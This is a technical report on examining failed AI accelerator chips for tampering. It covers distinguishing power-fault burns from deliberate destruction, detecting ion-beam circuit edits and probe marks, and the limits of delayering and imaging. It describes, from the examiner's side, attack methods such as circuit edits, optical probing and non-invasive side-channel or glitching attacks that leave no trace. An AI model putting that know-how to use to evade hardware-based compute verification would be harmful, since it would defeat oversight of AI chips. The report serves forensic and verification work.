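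Wunsch and Bell also tested their formula on junctions much larger than the transistors in an AI chip. The smallest had an area of 0.0001 square centimetres, about a million times the area each transistor takes up on an H100. They offered the formula for order-of-magnitude estimates. Vandre (1972) found good agreement with the theory in two logic chips, which burned out from pulses of less than 100 volts lasting about 100 nanoseconds, but those chips had only a few logic gates each. For an accelerator, the formula is more useful for checking whether an owner's story is physically plausible than for working out what happened.

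### Latch-up and power faults

The event that starts a burn may supply very little of the energy that does the damage. In latch-up, a disturbance switches on an unintended path through the silicon between the supply and ground. Electrostatic discharge is a common trigger. The path normally stays on until the power goes off, and IEEE's *Electrostatic discharge* notes that the current through it can destroy the chip.

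*ESD and Disturbance Cases in Electrostatic Protected Areas* (Tamminen, Viheriäkoski and colleagues, 2015) describes a factory where tens of USB cards in the programming equipment failed within a short period during a dry winter. Handling had charged the products' plastic cases, so each product could discharge through the cable when a worker plugged it in. The static readings were well below the factory's alarm limits, but the weak discharge triggered latch-up, which damaged the cards. The factory solved the problem by clipping two cheap magnetic filters onto the cable. An examiner who received one of the cards without this history would probably have blamed its power supply.

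An accelerator's power supply can also start the damage. The regulators on many boards have a 12-volt input, and if a switch inside one of them fails in the closed position, the processor can receive the full 12 volts. A processor with an internal short circuit can also overload and burn out a healthy regulator, so finding both parts burned does not show which failed first.

Other power faults leave no obvious damage on the board. Nagalikar and colleagues describe microcontrollers that had developed short circuits in similar areas of the die. The chip drew more than 2 amperes as it powered up, and the customer's board had too little copper to carry this current reliably, so the supply voltage swung and overstressed the chip. The investigators could not have seen the missing copper by examining the die, and noticed it when they compared the customer's board with Texas Instruments' evaluation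 board.

Repair work can also burn a chip. Nagalikar and colleagues mention another case, in which a soldering iron with a broken ground connection had 60 volts on its tip and caused repeated failures. If an accelerator has both fresh solder and a burned input circuit, a careless repair could explain both.

### Cooling failure

An accelerator can overheat very quickly without its cooler. A die 8 square centimetres in area and 0.78 millimetres thick needs about one joule to warm by one degree. At 700 watts, it would warm by about 700 degrees a second if no heat escaped. In practice, some heat spreads into the package, and temperature sensors trigger the processor to slow down and then shut off. A cooling failure should therefore usually shut the processor down before it burns.

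If the protection fails and the temperature keeps rising, lead-free solder melts at about 220°C, copper at 1,085°C and silicon at 1,414°C. Poor cooling tends to cause widespread damage, such as dried thermal paste, a darkened substrate, separated layers and distorted solder joints. Melting a tiny spot of copper in an otherwise undamaged package takes a concentrated source of heat, almost always an electric current.

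An owner who blames a failed cooler for such a spot is giving an incomplete explanation, but not necessarily a dishonest one. Hot silicon leaks more current, which heats it further, so a cooling failure can end in an electrical burn at the hottest point. The examiner should look for milder heat damage around the burn and check whether the temperature log shows a rise before the failure.

### Why laboratories need a neutral name

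A burn on a failed chip shows that the material got too hot, but it doesn't prove electrical overstress. The Industry Council on ESD Target Levels, a group of chip makers and electronics companies, counts an event as overstress only if it exceeds the part's limits, and a defective chip can burn while its supply stays within them. Failure analysts often write "electrical overstress" in a report as soon as they see a burn. In *Understanding Electrical Overstress* (2016), known as White Paper 4, the council considers that label premature, though it accepts that the analysts may often be right.

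White Paper 4 therefore recommends using the term "electrically induced physical damage" (EIPD) until the manufacturer and customer have investigated possible root causes together. It covers melted silicon, melted wires, heat damage to the package and other harm from excess current or voltage.

Word choice matters even more in a tampering case. If an owner reports a power surge and the laboratory writes "overstress", the laboratory seems to have confirmed the owner's account, even though it has found only a burn. The same word could also count unfairly against an owner whose chip had a manufacturing defect.

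The maximum limits can be uncertain. White Paper 4 notes that some manufacturers set them very cautiously, while others set them close to the point of damage. The limits also depend on how long the stress lasts. *The Dilemma Between Customers and Suppliers on EOS Failures*, from *In Compliance*, gives the example of a part rated for 3 volts that receives up to 7 volts for a few microseconds or milliseconds. The published rating may not cover such brief events, so even a perfect voltage record might not show whether the part was overstressed.

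White Paper 4 also reports a survey of more than 80 companies:

- Respondents linked more than 20% of all failures, and 30% of electrical failures, to overstress. This made it the largest known cause of returns.
- More than 40% of respondents named the field as the most common place for the damage to occur.
- Mistakes made with the power on, such as inserting a part wrongly or switching on supplies in the wrong order, were the most widely reported root cause. They accounted for over 20% of returns with this kind of damage.
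- Among companies that were most confident of finding root causes, most put connecting live equipment, excess voltage, power surges and wrongly oriented parts among their top causes.

These are companies' own estimates from about a decade ago and cover electronics in general, so they can't be used as a rate for accelerators. They roughly agree with the more recent range from Nagalikar and colleagues, and they show that ordinary mistakes account for a good share of burned chips.

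The EOS/ESD Association's *Recommended Information Flow for Potential EOS Issues* (standard practice ANSI/ESD SP27.1, 2018) requires analysts to use the term "electrically induced physical damage" (EIPD) during the first stage of an investigation. It was written for carmakers and their suppliers, on the assumption that electricity caused the heat. An examiner looking for tampering can't assume this, because somebody could also burn a package from the outside with a flame or a hot-air tool. If the charring is worst on the outer surface and fades towards the die, even calling the damage "electrically induced" is premature.

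### Different causes, same damage

SP27.1 warns that different stresses can create the same failure signature, meaning the visible pattern of damage and its electrical symptoms. It adds that finding the root cause is often impossible.

Gaertner's *Year in Review* gives an example from the chip maker Infineon. Engineers damaged one device with a 15,000-volt pulse like the discharge from a charged person, which produced a current of about 10 amperes. They damaged another with a steady voltage 3 volts above the point where the device breaks down, at 300 milliamperes, twice its maximum rating. Gaertner compared photographs of both with a device that had failed in the field and could not determine from them which stress had caused the failure. The usual distinction between small, brief discharges and large, long overstress did not help, even though this kind of pulse lasts less than a microsecond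 and the steady voltage was applied continuously.

A circuit board can hold far more charge than a single chip, so when a charged board touches metal, the discharge can leave a burn that looks like a power fault. Welsher reports a 2008 estimate, credited to Olney, that such discharges actually cause up to half of supposed overstress failures.

Tamminen and colleagues traced one such case. Hard disks were failing in a factory's final test, and their supplier reported damage from electrical overstress or electrostatic discharge. Each disk sat in a rubber cushion that had become charged as the disk slid in. The disk's metal case measured less than 100 volts in its feeder but more than 1,000 volts when a worker picked it up, because moving it away from the feeder lowered its capacitance. The disk discharged into the main board when the worker pressed its connector into place. The investigators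 would probably have missed this if they had measured only the resting disk.

In *Electric Field Control*, Stevens argues that board and cable discharges explain most overstress cases whose cause is unknown. Factories that adopted Stevens's method of removing static reported 50 to 70% fewer failures. The theory is plausible, but these figures come from the method's inventor, who did not compare them with figures from similar factories that did not use it. Even if the figures are right, the remaining 30 to 50% of failures had another cause or were discharges the method did not prevent.

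Some burns are not caused by an outside electrical event. *Non-EOS root causes of EOS-like damage* (Righter, Wolfe and Hajjar, 2014) describes cases in which damage that looked like overstress began in packaging, manufacturing or testing. As a hypothetical example, a speck of metal left between two wires at the factory might cause no trouble until it shifts and joins them. The normal supply current then melts the area, and the burn could destroy the speck, so the damage looks like ordinary overstress.

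De La Cruz (2019), in *A Systematic Failure Analysis Approach to Determine True Electrical Overstress Failures*, is more optimistic. The paper presents a method for distinguishing chips run outside their limits from chips with a latent defect, a flaw present from the start that caused no failure at first. De La Cruz reports that the method accurately determines the root cause and illustrates it with case studies, which can show that a method works but not how often it fails. An inspector would also need to know whether the overstress was deliberate, because an accident and sabotage can both push a chip outside its limits.

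A laboratory's ability to find the root cause seems to depend mainly on what it knows about how the chip was used. White Paper 4 concludes that analysis of the chip alone can identify the damage and the probable path of the current, but not the event that caused them. It warns that the root cause may be impossible to find when there is only one damaged part or when nobody knows the conditions in which it failed. An inspector may face both problems at once, with a single burned accelerator and an owner whose account is in question.

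### Explaining a burn on a suspect chip

A burned site on a returned accelerator has at least four possible explanations. Two of them, tampering and deliberate destruction, can apply together, because the owner may have destroyed the chip to remove traces of earlier tampering.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Power fault | A damaged regulator, or failures at the same moment in machines on the same supply | A healthy board and a burn that its supplies could not have caused |
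| Latent defect | The same damage in other chips from the lot, or a flaw still visible beside the burn | Signs that the burn began with a high voltage from outside |
| Failed interference | Signs of access to the die near the burn, or an unexplained off period before the failure | An untouched package, and reliable records of a failure during normal work |
| Deliberate destruction | Damage that needed more voltage than the board could supply, or a chip that worked normally until its removal | A recorded fault that also damaged neighbouring machines |

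The examiner should usually start with the board, measuring each regulator and looking for burned connectors, cracked capacitors and signs of coolant. Many digital regulators also save a code for their last fault, which the laboratory may be able to read even though the processor is dead. If the board has no fault, the laboratory can connect an artificial load in place of the processor and measure the supply voltages as they switch on. Gaertner also recommends asking whether the system worked after someone replaced the failed part. If the replacement burned in the same way, the board or power supply is the likely cause.

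Comparing a failure with others helps show whether its cause is shared or isolated. According to Gaertner, car-industry practice is to investigate repeated failures of the same component much more deeply than a single failure. A group of burned accelerators on one power supply suggests a surge. Burns at the same spot in chips from different data centres more likely come from a design or manufacturing fault.

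A single burn in the circuits that hold the private key deserves more attention, but it can happen by chance. Suppose an operator with 450 failed accelerators a year finds burns in 30% of them, and the security circuits take up 1% of each die. If burns fell at random, 450 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 1.35 chips a year would have a burn in the security circuits. Real burns tend to occur near power and signal connections, so the examiner should compare the location with burns on other returned chips of the same model.

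Power logs can show whether the accelerator was running when it failed, but they may miss the event itself. If the system records the voltage once a second, a surge lasting one millisecond has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of coinciding with a reading. The log may still show the surge's effects, such as several machines restarting together. Texas Instruments' *Motor Drive Forum Top FAQs* (2015) notes that finding the source of excess supply voltage requires monitoring the system's supply. This is impossible once the accelerator has left the data centre, so records from the building's power equipment are useful, especially if another company keeps them.

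The laboratory can also try to reproduce the damage on reference chips, and Gaertner reports that controlled experiments often succeed. But Gaertner's photographs show that two very different stresses can produce the same damage, so a match shows only that an explanation is possible. A failure to reproduce the damage can be more informative. If the owner blames a surge on the main supply, but surges of every plausible size burn the reference chips in a different place, the owner's explanation is probably wrong.

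These trials should use the same kind of board and power supply, because the current that flows after the first fault often does most of the damage. The trials could destroy several expensive accelerators, so the laboratory should first use cheaper evidence to narrow the possibilities. If the cause remains unclear, the report should describe the burn as EIPD of unknown origin and list the explanations the examiner could not rule out.

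## Finding probe marks and circuit edits in the silicon

A circuit edit can leave material in the chip that ordinary use could not have put there, whereas a burn seldom shows who or what caused it. But an edit is hard to find because it may be a thousand times narrower than a human hair, on a die the size of a large postage stamp, and the examiner may have to strip away most of the chip's wiring to look for it.

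### What an ion beam leaves behind

A focused ion beam fires ions, or charged atoms, at the chip. Asadi and Varshney explain in *Focused Ion Beam (FIB)* that each ion sets off a series of collisions, and a surface atom flies off if it gains enough energy. This process, called sputtering, cuts into the chip. To add material, the operator releases a gas near the surface. The beam breaks up the gas molecules, leaving some of their contents, such as platinum or tungsten, behind as a solid.

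Some of the beam's ions also stay in the chip. Gallium is still the most common ion source, according to *Roadmap for focused ion beam technologies* (Höflich, Hobler and colleagues, 2023). Other commercial instruments use helium, neon, plasmas or metal alloys, so an examiner who looks only for gallium could miss an edit.

The traces do not extend far from the cut. *Induced Optical Losses in Optoelectronic Devices due to Focused Ion Beam Damages* (2012) calculated that gallium would settle about 23 nanometres deep and spread sideways by 30 nanometres on average, with none more than 70 nanometres from where the beam hit. Those figures are for materials used in optical devices, so the distances in silicon and copper will differ. The collisions also disorder the crystal, in a layer that Asadi and Varshney put at about 21 nanometres thick at a beam energy of 30 kiloelectronvolts (keV) and about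 2 nanometres at 5 keV. A laboratory that polishes away 100 nanometres too much could remove both the gallium and the damage.

Deposited metal is easier to recognise because it is much less pure than factory wiring, which is nearly pure copper inside a thin metal lining. *Focused ion beam-induced platinum deposition with a low-temperature cesium ion source* (Loeber, Laegel and colleagues, 2025) cites a deposit made with a gallium beam that was only 37% platinum by atom count, with 27% gallium, 22% carbon and 14% oxygen. Such deposits consist of platinum grains a few nanometres across, embedded in a carbon-rich material.

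Tungsten needs more care because many factories use it for the contacts to transistors. The examiner should check it for carbon, oxygen or beam ions. Patches of deposited oxide also contain impurities, but carbon alone is weak evidence of an edit there, since the insulation in modern chips often contains carbon by design.

The amount of gallium in deposited platinum varies widely. *Use of PtC Nanotips for Low-Voltage Quantum Tunneling Applications* reports about 10% in platinum deposited with an ion beam and none in platinum deposited with an electron beam. *Optimization of Pt-C Deposits by Cryo-FIBID* reports 2 to 7% in deposits made on a cooled surface at 5 keV and none at 30 keV, possibly because the amount was too small to detect. Even if the examiner found no gallium in platinum joining two copper wires, the platinum would still need an explanation.

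### Detecting the traces

Analysts usually identify a suspicious deposit using an electron microscope with an X-ray detector. The electrons make each element in the sample emit X-rays at characteristic energies, which the detector measures in a technique called energy-dispersive X-ray spectroscopy (EDS or EDX). On a thin slice of the chip, EDS can detect less than 0.1% of an element in a spot about a nanometre across, according to NIST, the US standards institute.

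Other instruments analyse an exposed surface. Auger spectroscopy measures the energies of electrons that the surface emits, and X-ray photoelectron spectroscopy (XPS) does the same under X-rays. Secondary ion mass spectrometry (SIMS) is far more sensitive, but it uses up the material it measures because it knocks atoms off the surface to identify them by mass. The figures below for these instruments come from Smentkowski's table in *Introduction to a special issue on surface analysis*.

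| Trace | Instrument | Finest detail | Smallest detectable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposited metal or implanted ions in a thin slice | Electron microscope with EDS | About 1 nm | Below 0.1% |
| Deposited metal on an exposed surface | Auger spectroscopy | 7 nm | About 0.1% |
| Faint traces of beam ions on a surface | Time-of-flight SIMS | 60 nm | Parts per million to parts per billion |
| Residue over a wider area | XPS | 3 µm | About 0.1% |
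| Damaged crystal in a thin slice | Electron diffraction | About 1 nm | Shows as a change in the diffraction pattern |

SIMS cannot achieve its best resolution and its best sensitivity in the same measurement. A measurement 60 nanometres square and 1 nanometre deep covers about 180,000 silicon atoms. If a foreign element is present at one part per million, that volume contains 0.18 of its atoms on average, so there is usually none to detect. The examiner has to measure a larger area to detect the element at that concentration.

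Measuring a larger area also dilutes the signal from a small mark. If a deposit 50 nanometres wide is 10% gallium, gallium would make up only about 0.003% of the atoms in an XPS spot 3 micrometres wide, far below the detection limit. A chemical survey of the whole die could therefore miss the edit, so these instruments are more useful once the examiner has a particular spot to check.

### Thinned silicon and needle marks

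Anyone working on a face-down die from the back must first get through the silicon. Covic, Shi and colleagues modelled this kind of probing on three recent generations of chip in *Contact-to-Silicide Probing Attacks on Integrated Circuits and Countermeasures*. The openings that reached the transistors were 22 to 57 nanometres wide. In one version of the model, the thinned area around them was 100 micrometres on each side, more than 1,700 times as wide as the largest opening.

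It is therefore better to look for the thinned area first. An examiner can see a pit that size under an ordinary microscope with low-angle light, unless someone has filled it or polished the surface flat. Infrared light shows the thickness of the remaining silicon, because reflections from its two faces interfere. Factories also thin wafers, but they grind the whole surface evenly, so a local dip that is missing from the reference chip is much harder to attribute to the factory.

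A probing attack on a wire leaves a milled hole and often a small metal contact deposited for the probe needle, as Wang, Forte and colleagues (2017) describe in *Probing Attacks on Integrated Circuits*. Reading signals optically through the silicon requires neither, so thinned silicon may be the only mark.

Needles leave marks of their own. A needle pressed against soft metal leaves a scratch or a small crater, usually with a ridge of displaced metal at one end. Factories make similar marks when they test each die before packaging it, so the examiner needs to tell the two apart:

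- Factory needles touch pads or solder bumps intended for testing. They have no reason to touch a narrow wire inside the chip.
- Factory marks appear in much the same places on every die of the same design, because the same set of needles tests them all. A reference chip should have them too.
- Later manufacturing steps cover factory marks. A scratch underneath undisturbed solder and filler is older than the package, whereas a scratch that cuts through a finished layer is more recent than that layer.

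Solder bumps melt when the die is attached to its substrate, which can smooth out any factory probe marks on them, so missing marks are not suspicious in themselves.

### Foreign metal between two wires

The strongest physical sign of a deliberate act is a conductor of foreign material, such as platinum mixed with gallium and carbon, that joins two wires the designers kept apart. Wear can also join wires, but only with metal already in the chip. Electromigration can push copper out of one wire until it touches another. Moisture and voltage can make metal dissolve and grow back as thin branches, and a burn can melt two wires together.

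Two kinds of accident can introduce foreign metal. A stray particle may land on a wafer during manufacture, but later layers should then cover it without a break. Solder can also flow into a crack, and the metal will then contain tin and follow the crack's shape. A beam deposit usually sits in or beside a straight-walled hole that passes through layers the factory had already finished.

The examiner therefore needs to establish that the material is foreign, that it connects the two wires electrically, and that it arrived after the layers around it. A dark line between two wires in a microscope image doesn't establish any of these, because dirt or leftover metal from the laboratory's own polishing can look the same. EDS analysis of a thin slice through the suspected bridge can usually determine the composition and the order of the layers. The examiner should measure the electrical connection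 before cutting the slice.

A cut without any added metal is weaker evidence, because an electromigration void can resemble it. If the cut disconnects a security circuit, the examiner should look for beam ions in the walls of the cut and a route to it from the surface. Even a confirmed edit shows only that somebody changed the chip on purpose, and that person may have worked for the chip's manufacturer.

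### Edits with an innocent explanation

Chip makers use circuit edits to correct design mistakes before paying for a new production run. *An Introduction to the FIB (Focused Ion Beam)* (2025) describes this as well-established laboratory work that can yield a chip that behaves much like the corrected product, weeks or months before that product exists. Engineers sometimes edit finished modules for use in complete systems.

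Some edited chips leave the manufacturer. Akerson (2023), in *Fundamentals of Circuit Edit*, writes that working prototypes go to internal software, validation and manufacturing teams, and can also help customers design their products. An early sample with a legitimate circuit edit could end up in a customer's server. Akerson adds that the operator reseals the surface after an edit, so a neat repair is not a sign of concealment.

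The manufacturer's records should identify a prototype that was edited for debugging, but comparing the edit with other versions of the design is a better check. Engineers edit a prototype to try out a correction, so the same change will often appear in the next version of the chip. Debugging is a good explanation for a new connection that also exists in the later design, but not for a change that disables a security check and matches no version of the design. It is also a less likely explanation if the chip was made long after the design was final, because engineers would have had little reason to edit it.

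Earlier failure analysis leaves a different pattern. Preparing samples for electron microscopes is still the leading use of ion beams, according to Höflich and colleagues. Analysts often deposit a strip of platinum to protect the surface, then cut a trench beside it to expose a fault. This leaves platinum and gallium on the chip, but the strip lies on the surface and usually connects nothing. The trench also tends to destroy the circuits it passes through, so failure analysis is unlikely to explain the marks on a chip that kept working for a year after they were made.

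The third innocent source of gallium is the examiner's own ion beam, so gallium found in a slice that was cut with gallium is weak evidence of tampering. *High-harmonic generation along a structural phase transition in silicon* (2026) shows one way to deal with this problem. The researchers had implanted gallium in silicon and planned to cut the slice with gallium too, so they first coated the surface with 40 nanometres of carbon to keep the beam's gallium separate from the implanted gallium. They could then map the implanted gallium, which lay within 70 nanometres of the silicon surface, although they had to amplify its signal 30 times to make it visible beside the silicon and oxygen.

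A carbon layer protects only the surface it covers, so gallium can still reach the freshly cut sides of the slice. For a disputed chip, the laboratory could cut with xenon instead. Any gallium it found would then have been there before the examination, unless the instrument was contaminated. The laboratory could test for contamination by cutting a reference chip in the same way.

### Searching a whole die

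An H100's processor die has an area of 814 square millimetres. Imaging it at 5 nanometres per pixel, fine enough to put about four pixels across a 22-nanometre opening, requires:

814 × 10^12 nm² / 25 nm² ≈ 3.3 × 10^13 pixels per layer

At 20 million pixels a second, imaging one layer takes about 19 days, not counting the time to move the sample or refocus. At one byte per pixel, each layer would fill about 33 terabytes. If the chip has 15 layers to inspect, imaging alone takes about nine months.

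Infrared light could provide a faster, coarser check. *Rapid Mapping of Digital Integrated Circuit Logic Gates via Multi-Spectral Backside Imaging* (Adato, Uyar and colleagues, 2016) proposes identifying each logic gate by how it reflects several wavelengths through the back of the silicon, instead of resolving its wires. The paper estimates that this would take 2 to 3 minutes per square centimetre, or less than half an hour for an H100 die. But the method was tested only in simulations of six types of gate from an older generation, where it was nearly 90% accurate. At a 10% error rate, it would misidentify 100 million gates on a chip with a billion. It also covers only the gates and the lowest wiring, so it could miss an edit in the upper wiring layers.

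Searching for different marks at different scales is more practical. At one micrometre per pixel, imaging the back of the die takes only 814 million pixels, or about 41 seconds at the same speed. This resolution is enough to reveal a pit 100 micrometres wide, and the examiner can then image the area around it in detail.

Examiners can narrow the search further by examining only the circuits an attacker would have most reason to interfere with. These are the circuits that store the private key, check firmware signatures, lock the test connections or record the chip's work. If they take up 1% of the die, examining them takes about 4.5 hours for one layer and just under three days for 15 layers.

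The examiner needs the manufacturer's design file to locate those circuits. *Converting a superseded Raith electron beam pattern generator* (2026) describes a free tool that turns such a file into a list of places to photograph and lets an electron microscope collect the images unattended. The tool was built for research chips, but the same approach would suit a search of selected circuits.

The main risk is searching the wrong part of the die, because a security signal may travel several millimetres and someone could cut or redirect it anywhere along the way. The search should therefore cover the full length of each important wire and the circuits at its ends, along with some randomly chosen areas that have no security function. If similar odd marks turn up in those random areas, they are more likely to come from manufacturing or the laboratory's preparation.

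### What delayering destroys

Most of the wiring is hidden from an electron microscope until the laboratory removes the layers above it. Laboratories do this with chemicals, polishing or ion beams, and photograph each layer before going on to the next. In *SoK*, a review of 187 papers on reconstructing circuits from finished hardware, Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026) describe how easily the process goes wrong. Uneven removal can leave residue in one place and erase part of a layer in another. Dust hides wires, and residue can build up electric charge under the microscope and distort the image.

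Researchers usually deal with preparation errors by using several copies of the same chip. Karadağ and colleagues conclude that perfect results require more than one sample because some of these errors are irreversible. In a tampering case, reference chips can fill gaps in the examiner's knowledge of the original design, but they can't replace a missing piece of the returned chip, such as the only edited connection if polishing removes it.

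The laboratory should practise removing layers on a reference chip and cut a cross-section through it to measure each layer. On the returned chip, it should stop and analyse anything unusual before removing more material. A beam-drilled hole passes through several layers, so it should appear at the same position in images of successive layers, whereas a speck of dust normally appears in only one image.

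Starting from the back removes the silicon and any pit or polish marks in it, while starting from the solder side preserves the back for longer but removes the upper wiring first. The laboratory should finish recording the back before starting from either side.

Destroying the chip also makes the result hard for others to check. The workshop notes *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming* include the question of whether an examiner could stop partway and keep the remaining parts as evidence. According to the notes, a partly destroyed chip may also no longer be able to prove its identity electronically. An examiner who finds a suspicious connection should leave part of it intact where possible, and photograph it with nearby features that identify the die.

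### Comparing four chips with their designs

In the best public test of this kind of search, *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023) examined whether an inspector could find unauthorised changes that a factory had made to a chip's logic. They used four chips from the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre manufacturing generations, where a smaller number means a newer process with finer features.

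One group planted ten differences between each chip and its design files, and another tried to find them without knowing where they were. The researchers could not alter the finished chips, so Moos changed the design files instead, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. This created the kind of mismatch that would appear if a factory had departed from the design. The changes involved standard cells, the small ready-made blocks that perform logical operations. Four were extra cells in places where the design had only filler, and six were cells swapped for a different type.

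The searchers removed the silicon from the back and photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope. Their software searched for extra cells by looking for vias where there should have been only filler. It searched for swapped cells by comparing each cell with another that had the same label in the design.

| Generation | Cells checked | Area | Imaging time | Extra cells found | Swapped cells found | False alarms |
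|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.089 mm² | About 34 hours | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.848 mm² | About 23 hours | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.052 mm² | About 53 hours | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.962 mm² | About 36 hours | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 |

In total, the searchers found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were on the newest chip, which also had the most false alarms. They flagged 367 cells on it, but only seven were real changes. A person could check 360 false alarms, but at the same rate, a chip with a billion cells would produce about 245,000.

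Imaging an accelerator would also take far longer. At the pace of the 28-nanometre test, one layer of an 814 mm² die would take about three and a half years, compared with 19 days at the speed assumed earlier. Better equipment could improve the detection rate. Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum suggest using electron microscopes designed for imaging chips, and working in a clean room because one speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells on the 28-nanometre chip.

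Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, later reanalysed the images by comparing the exact positions of the vias. They found all 24 swapped cells, including the three that the first method had missed. For swapped cells, false alarms fell from 136 to 30 on the 90-nanometre chip and from 343 to 91 on the 28-nanometre chip. But they rose from 11 to 16 on the 40-nanometre chip, and from 6 to more than 5,000 on the 65-nanometre chip, where the software mistook bright flaws in the images for vias. (The paper's text reports an improvement on three chips, but its results table shows only two.)

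The reanalysis also found that some cells with different functions look almost or exactly alike in these images, a limit that better software can't remove. The newest generation had the most such pairs. The original test swapped cells at random, so it seldom included the hardest cases, and its success rate probably overstates how well the method would detect carefully chosen changes.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to a returned accelerator. The test covered changes made during manufacturing, and an edit to a finished chip works differently. Such an edit should be easier to find in some ways, because it can leave holes, beam ions and foreign metal that a factory change would not. It is harder to find in other ways, because it may affect a wire higher up, and the searchers looked only at the lowest layer. Their preparation also removed silicon that somebody might have cut through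 to reach the circuit, and none of their chips had burned.

A more relevant test would use accelerators with real circuit edits. A manufacturer could supply a few that it had edited for its own debugging, mixed with untouched chips and chips that had failed from ordinary causes. The workshop notes suggest similarly planting modified chips to catch careless examiners. Including burned chips would also show how much harder it is to find edits in damaged chips.

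### Automated reading and X-rays

Software will have to read most of the images, because nobody could inspect trillions of pixels by eye. Deep learning now recognises chip structures better than older image-processing methods, but noise and uneven image quality still cause errors, according to *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation* (2026). *SAMSEM* (2026) warns that noise or distortion can make two neighbouring wires appear joined. That error would look like an added connection, so the examiner should take a second image at higher magnification before treating an apparent connection as a finding.

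The software also needs training examples. *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026) notes that stripping and photographing even one chip takes so much time and money that a single organisation struggles to collect enough. Little public work covers chips as advanced as an accelerator. Karadağ and colleagues found only four papers on chips with FinFETs, the fin-shaped transistors that an H100 uses, and none on the newer design that is replacing them. Manufacturers and government laboratories may be well ahead of the published research. Even perfect software would not shorten the weeks of preparation and imaging.

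X-rays could image the circuits without stripping the chip. *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023) describes earlier work that imaged chips from a 16-nanometre process at a resolution of 18.9 nanometres. The technique, laminography, tilts and rotates a flat sample in the beam, which suits the shape of a chip. The paper's deep-learning method made image reconstruction up to 9.57 times faster. But Dorschel and colleagues note that non-destructive X-ray imaging this fine has so far needed a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that few laboratories have on site.

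Three-dimensional scanners that fit in an ordinary laboratory are improving but remain slow. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) reports a scan of about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a 130-nanometre chip in just over 10 hours. The researchers estimate that a scan of under two hours would have given similar quality. If the security circuits covered 1% of an H100 die and the wiring were 10 micrometres thick, covering that volume would take about 68,000 such scans, or more than 15 years at two hours each.

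A single suspicious spot is much easier to scan. A block of wiring 10 micrometres on each side fits within one scan, and platinum absorbs X-rays more strongly than copper. If the resolution is good enough for that chip, the examiner could see whether a deposit joins two wires before cutting into them. The X-rays would not identify a small amount of gallium, so the laboratory would still need a slice for chemical analysis, but it would know exactly where to cut.

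## Tampering that leaves little trace, and damage that destroys the evidence

A laboratory examination can miss tampering because some attacks leave no marks, and a severe burn can destroy the part of the die where marks would have been. In both cases, the best evidence may come from record-keeping set up before the chip failed.

### Attacks that leave the chip unchanged

Non-invasive attacks normally leave no tamper evidence. Skorobogatov includes among them measurements of the time a calculation takes, the power it uses and the radio waves it gives off, all of which can depend on the secret key involved. Other non-invasive attacks briefly disturb the supply voltage or clock signal so that the chip makes a mistake.

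Measuring a chip's power use doesn't change the chip, so an examiner can't detect it from the chip itself. Deliberately disturbing the chip's operation may also leave no mark if it succeeds. If it goes wrong, it may burn the chip, but the burn would look like damage from any other power fault.

According to Skorobogatov, these attacks were already becoming harder by 2010, partly because supply voltages had fallen from 5 volts to 1 volt and complex circuits produced more electrical noise. Accelerators are far more complex than the chips of that time, so they may be even harder to attack. This difficulty makes an attack less likely to succeed, but it doesn't leave any sign for an examiner to look for.

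Optical probing uses infrared light to observe the transistors through the back of the silicon, without touching the circuits. Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues report in *Is Backside the New Backdoor in Modern SoCs?* that removing the lid can be enough to allow probing when the die is mounted face-down. Some methods may also need the silicon to be thinned.

These attacks limit Shavit's claim that most hardware attacks damage the chip in ways an owner could hardly hide. The claim holds for microprobing and circuit edits, as long as the marked area survives and the laboratory examines it. It does not hold for attacks that measure timing, power or emissions, or that successfully disturb the supply or clock. Whether it holds for optical probing depends on the package. If the chip has a lid, removing it breaks the glue seam, and an examiner can often detect the break. On a bare die, the only sign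 may be fresh thermal paste, which an ordinary cooler change also leaves.

Methods that leave no damage might account for most actual attacks, even if most methods do leave damage. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) want protection against non-invasive attacks because those could scale to many chips. An owner who wanted to cheat on thousands of chips would therefore have good reason to choose a method that leaves no damage.

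The theft of a key may still be discovered outside the laboratory. If two devices prove their identity with the same key at the same time, at least one is not genuine, and whoever checks the proofs can notice the duplicate use without opening either device.

### What damage removes

Burning usually destroys the most evidence. It can melt neighbouring wires together, erase the edges of a cut and vaporise some of the material. The composition of the metal may still be informative after its shape is lost. If a burn melts a platinum bridge between two copper wires, the platinum mixes with the copper and remains after the metal hardens. The examiner could then show that foreign metal was present, but not that it ever joined the wires. Some manufacturing processes put a little platinum in the contacts to transistors, so the examiner would also need to check a reference chip for platinum.

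Mixing also dilutes the evidence. Suppose a deposit 50 nanometres across is 40% platinum, and a burn mixes it evenly into a molten region 500 nanometres across. The region has 1,000 times the volume, so platinum makes up about 0.04% of it. That is below the detection limit of an electron microscope's X-ray detector, which is roughly 0.1%, but SIMS is more sensitive and might still detect it.

Cracking moves material but removes little of it, so the laboratory can often match the two sides of a crack and trace a wire across the gap if someone kept the loose fragments. A wire that broke with the die should be broken where the crack crosses it, whereas a deliberate cut could be anywhere along the wire.

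Corrosion can dissolve copper and carry it away, leaving hollows where the wires were. The surrounding insulation may still preserve the outline of the wiring. Platinum resists corrosion much better than copper, so a platinum deposit could outlast the wires it joined.

The examiner should mark the destroyed areas on a map of the die. If a burn has destroyed a fifth of the security circuits, the examiner can't rule out an edit in that fifth, even after finding none in the rest.

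### Recovering data from a destroyed chip

Stored data can survive severe damage nearby. In August, Skorobogatov and Vertal (2026) reported in *World-First SEM-based Recovery of Crash EDR Data from the EEPROM* that they had recovered all the data from a burned-out memory chip in the airbag control module of a Mercedes-Benz van. The chip was an EEPROM, which keeps data without power by trapping electric charge in its cells.

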